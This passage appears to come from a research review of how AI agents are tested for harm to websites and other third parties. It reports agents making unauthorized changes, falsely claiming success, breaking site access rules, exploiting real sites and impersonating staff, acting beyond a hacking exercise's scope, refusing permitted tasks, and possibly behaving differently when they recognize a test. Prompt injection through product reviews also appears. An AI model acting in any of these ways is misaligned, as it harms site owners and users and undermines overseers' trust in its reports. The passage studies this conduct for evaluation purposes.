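Other benchmarks test whether an agent does damage while working on a harmless request. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), 11 models each attempted 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. They made an unauthorized change in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for runs that achieve the goal but do damage, and studies them in programming agents, which might finish a job but delete unrelated files along the way. These benchmarks mostly cover harm to users, their colleagues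 and their computers. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) has a similar focus, listing harm to users, data and operating systems.

The most relevant results on disclosure come from *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026), which tested agents on tasks in simulated apps with everyday problems added, such as an error message that doesn't reveal whether a payment went through. With four kinds of problems at once, the share of runs in which agents claimed success they hadn't achieved, or actions they hadn't taken, rose from 27.4% to 61.4%. An agent's own report is therefore less reliable when something has gone wrong, which is when a site's owner would most need it.

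**Two tests count the website itself among the victims.** One is *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used a working copy of an online shop and recorded harm to the user, the sellers and the shop's platform. Wang and colleagues ran 264 attack cases a total of 3,168 times. Attacks hidden in content such as product reviews succeeded between about 42% and 69% of the time, depending on the agent. Harm to the platform included bypassing its permissions and trapping the agent in a loop, but the study recorded most of this harm as an extra label on attacks against users and sellers. Because every attack began with planted instructions, the test measures whether an agent resists prompt injection and provides little evidence about whether an agent would harm a site on its own initiative.

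*AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published test of an agent's own choices. The user gives the agent a link to something it needs, but the link is dead, behind a paywall, or closed to bots. The agent may look for a legitimate copy elsewhere, ask the user for help, or report that it can't do the task. It may not break the site's access rules, but nobody tells it this, because an agent on the real web has to infer it from the site. The test has 675 tasks on invented websites and 180 that replay recorded pages from real ones.

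Across 13 models, agents broke the rules in 11.0% of the invented tasks and 17.7% of the replayed ones. MiniMax-3.1-Flash broke them in 42.1% of the replayed tasks, compared with 10.6% for Claude Haiku 5.5. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model legitimately recovered 45.8% of blocked items, compared with 11.1% for the 8-billion-parameter model, but it also broke the rules in more runs (13.6% compared with 7.3%).

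Breaking an access rule is evidence of disregard for a site's owner, but it doesn't always cause damage. Reading one page that is closed to bots, for example, may do the owner no harm. Liu and colleagues count futile retries as wasted effort by the agent, not as a burden on the site. None of these benchmarks scores an agent for sending an exploit payload, editing a site through a GET request or overloading a server during an ordinary research task, which are the harms that agents caused or attempted in 2026.

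| Test | Size | What it mainly measures | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | 61,845 addresses | Recognition | The agent's user and operator |
| Zheng and colleagues | 4,939 actions | Recognition | Mainly the user, sometimes others |
| Zhou and colleagues | 600 tasks, five versions of each | All four | A person outside the conversation |
| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | 201 tasks | Restraint | The user and their contacts |
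| Lia and Dipta | 3,678 task versions | Restraint and disclosure | Mainly the user |
| Wang and colleagues | 264 attack cases | Resistance to planted instructions | The user, sellers and the shop |
| Liu and colleagues | 855 tasks | Restraint and honest reporting | The site, through its access rules |

### One hundred pairs of tasks

Pairs of tasks that differ only in whether a fetch does harm can test an agent as well as train it. Suppose an agent has to find an old entry on a copy of a volunteer-run wiki, and a link whose address ends in "removed" looks useful. According to the wiki's help page, opening such a link deletes the entry in one version of the task and shows already deleted entries in the other. The address and the user's request are the same in both, so an agent can't pass both versions just by reacting to the word "removed".

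Here are invented results for two agents on 100 such pairs:

| | Stops in harmful tasks | Stops in harmless tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 70 | 20 | 50 |
| Agent B | 95 | 90 | 5 |

Agent B would easily outscore Agent A on a test with only the harmful tasks, but it stops almost as often when the link is harmless. The task is harmful in 95 of the 185 cases where Agent B stops (51%, hardly better than guessing), compared with 70 of the 90 cases where Agent A stops (78%). If passing a pair requires stopping in the harmful version and continuing in the harmless one, Agent A passes at least 50 pairs and Agent B at most 10.

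Agent A would slightly outperform Agent B if the developer made it refuse, at random, seven of every eight requests it would otherwise have sent. It would then stop in about 96 harmful tasks and 90 harmless ones, which is one more harmful task than Agent B with the same number of false alarms. Most of Agent B's apparent caution therefore requires no understanding of the site.

Agent B's five-point difference might be luck. If Agent B ignored the help page and its behavior differed between the two versions in only five pairs, all five differences would still be in the same direction one time in sixteen. A developer would need many more pairs to detect a difference that small.

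An operator might still choose Agent B for work near hospital records, because it lets through 5 harmful requests and Agent A lets through 30. That choice would depend on how harmful the operator considers each kind of mistake, and an agent that opened nothing would be safer still. Harmful links are far rarer in ordinary browsing than in this test, so the base-rate problem would give Agent B even more false alarms for each harmful request it stops.

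Some real agents resemble Agent B. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 4,000 tasks in families of four, varying separately whether a task looks risky and whether the agent has permission to do it. GPT-5.5 behaved safely on 99.5% of the forbidden tasks that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the permitted tasks that looked risky. Some of those failures may reflect a lack of skill. But Kimi K3 was just as safe and completed 58.7%, so this level of safety doesn't require so many failures.

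Yang and colleagues also trained a small add-on that revises an agent's reasoning just before it acts, using what the agent has learned during the task. On average across ten systems, the completion rate for the permitted tasks that looked risky rose by 18.2 percentage points, and the rate of blocking forbidden actions rose by 5.4. If the agents had only refused more often, they would have completed fewer of the permitted tasks, so the add-on seems to have improved their judgement.

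### What reasoning and behaviour can each reveal

A tester can look for signs of noticing in the agent's written reasoning, though it may be incomplete. Zhou and colleagues warn that the reasoning may not reflect what drives the action, and Google's accidental penalty showed that training can teach a model to leave things out. Zhou and colleagues also used two other models to classify the reasoning, and counted a stated conflict only when both agreed.

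Pairs of tasks provide some evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's written reasoning. An agent that reliably stops in the harmful version and continues in the harmless one must have responded to the difference. But an agent that never noticed the harm and one that noticed and didn't care will both open the link in both versions. To tell them apart, the tester has to rely on their reasoning, on what they tell the user, or on an experiment, such as adding a plain statement of the harm to the user's request and running the task again. If the agent then stops, it probably hadn't worked out the harm before. If it still opens the link, a lack of information wasn't the reason.

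Models may also recognize a test. A copied wiki might have an invented name, no recent visitors and suspiciously tidy pages. An agent that notices this could behave better than usual because it expects to be graded. It could also behave worse, damaging the copy after considering the owner and correctly concluding that nobody would be hurt.

Models broke rules more often on replayed pages than on invented ones, which suggests that realism affects their behavior. Liu and colleagues think that genuine paywalls and bot checks lead models to break rules more often than synthetic ones do. The two sets contain different tasks, though, so the comparison doesn't prove this. A better test would run the same tasks on a crude copy and a convincing copy of the same pages.

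### The AISI runs and a missing rule

The hacking exercise that the UK's AISI ran in July 2026 was an unplanned test of whether agents show restraint without a stated rule. According to OpenAI (2026), the instructions identified the simulated networks that the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits. The agents also had live internet access to download tools, but AISI did not explicitly tell them how they could use it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then took two unsanctioned actions involving real accounts and services outside the exercise.

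The runs are more informative in one respect because the agent wasn't told to stay off strangers' systems. If it stays off them anyway, it isn't obeying an instruction to do so, and may have considered their owners. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it hadn't previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

But the runs can't show why GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the exercise. It might have missed that the services were real, known this and ignored it, or taken the open connection as permission. AISI can't yet determine when the agents understood that their actions had real effects, and its findings so far are mixed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the limits, but agents misbehaved in runs without it too.

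The numbers are also small. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one of its 35 runs. If the runs were independent, that result would fit a true share of runs with such actions anywhere from under 0.1% to about 15%. The other 34 runs don't prove that the model considered anyone's interests, since it may not have found a reason to leave the simulated networks.

Running the same exercise with and without an explicit internet rule would help to separate these explanations. If the unsanctioned actions disappeared when the rule was included, the model could hold back but hadn't worked out the limit for itself. A rule might not always be enough, though. *ScopeBench* (2026) gives agents 30 security tasks with a stated boundary and puts the goal outside it, so an agent that respects the boundary can only honestly report failure. Depending on the model, agents crossed the boundary in an estimated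 13% to 66% of attempts.

### When a test reaches a real site

Testing agents on the live web can cause the harm the test is meant to measure. In October 2026, agents in an outside company's alignment evaluation probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organization, and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that the agents did not access private data, but the organization still had to investigate three incidents.

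Testers should also block outside connections and check that no invented name matches a real domain. OpenAI describes an exercise by the security firm Irregular in which the models were told that they had no internet access. A configuration mistake had left them connected, and the name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain. A model exploited the real website, apparently taking it for part of the exercise. Since the testers had given the model false information, this is poor evidence that it disregards website owners.

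Even harmless exercises need supervision. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) launched agents only on websites the researchers controlled, but in extremely rare cases an agent left for someone else's site. The researchers were watching the agents, checked that these visits did no active harm, and were ready to stop them. AISI now plans to monitor its hacking exercises as they run, limit their network access more precisely, and check that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

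### Copies, researchers' own sites and public logs

Copies of websites are the best place to test an agent's judgement, as they are for grading it in training. Testing on a properly isolated copy puts no third party at risk. The tester can also plant a flaw in the copy and repeat the task with one detail changed. The main drawback is that the agent may recognize that the site is a copy, or may behave differently on the many real sites that the copy doesn't resemble.

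Public logs record what agents did to real sites during real work, so there is no doubt about whether the setting was convincing. But outsiders often can't identify the model, and Cable and colleagues had to grade parts of their timeline by how confident they were. It is also impossible to calculate from a site's log how often agents refrain, because an agent that reads a dangerous link and leaves it closed out of concern for the owner sends no request to the site.

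Researchers can get some of both by putting their own sites on the live web. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) asked AI services questions about test pages on two such sites. Each page contained a secret code and each address carried a label for the service, so the researchers could match every request to a question even if the visitor disguised its identity. OpenAI's and Anthropic's services typically sent one request per question, and xAI's sent six. When the site returned a temporary server error, Anthropic's service stopped after one request, while OpenAI's sent between three and eight. None of the services tested waited when the site returned an instruction to come back later.

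These figures measure the burden on the site, which the benchmarks above mostly leave out. But they reflect the companies' fetching software at least as much as their models. The software can request a page eight times after a single call from the model, and the model's input may not show the repeats.

| | Copies of sites | Researchers' own live sites | Public logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the tester change one detail and repeat the task? | Yes | Yes | No |
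| Can the tester measure damage to the site? | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Does the evidence show restraint? | Yes | Only if the tester also knows which task the agent had | No |
| Could the test harm a stranger? | Not if the copy is isolated | If the agent wanders off | No, the requests have already happened |
| Main weakness | The agent may recognize the test | Few sites, and the software obscures the model's choices | Missing records and unknown models |

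A developer can combine these methods by using paired tasks on copies to find out what a model notices, then searching records of its real work for the same mistakes. The companies that run agents have the best records, which can contain the user's request, the agent's reasoning and every address the agent tried to fetch, including those the fetch tool blocked. These records can also show an agent considering a harmful request and deciding against it, which no website's log will show.
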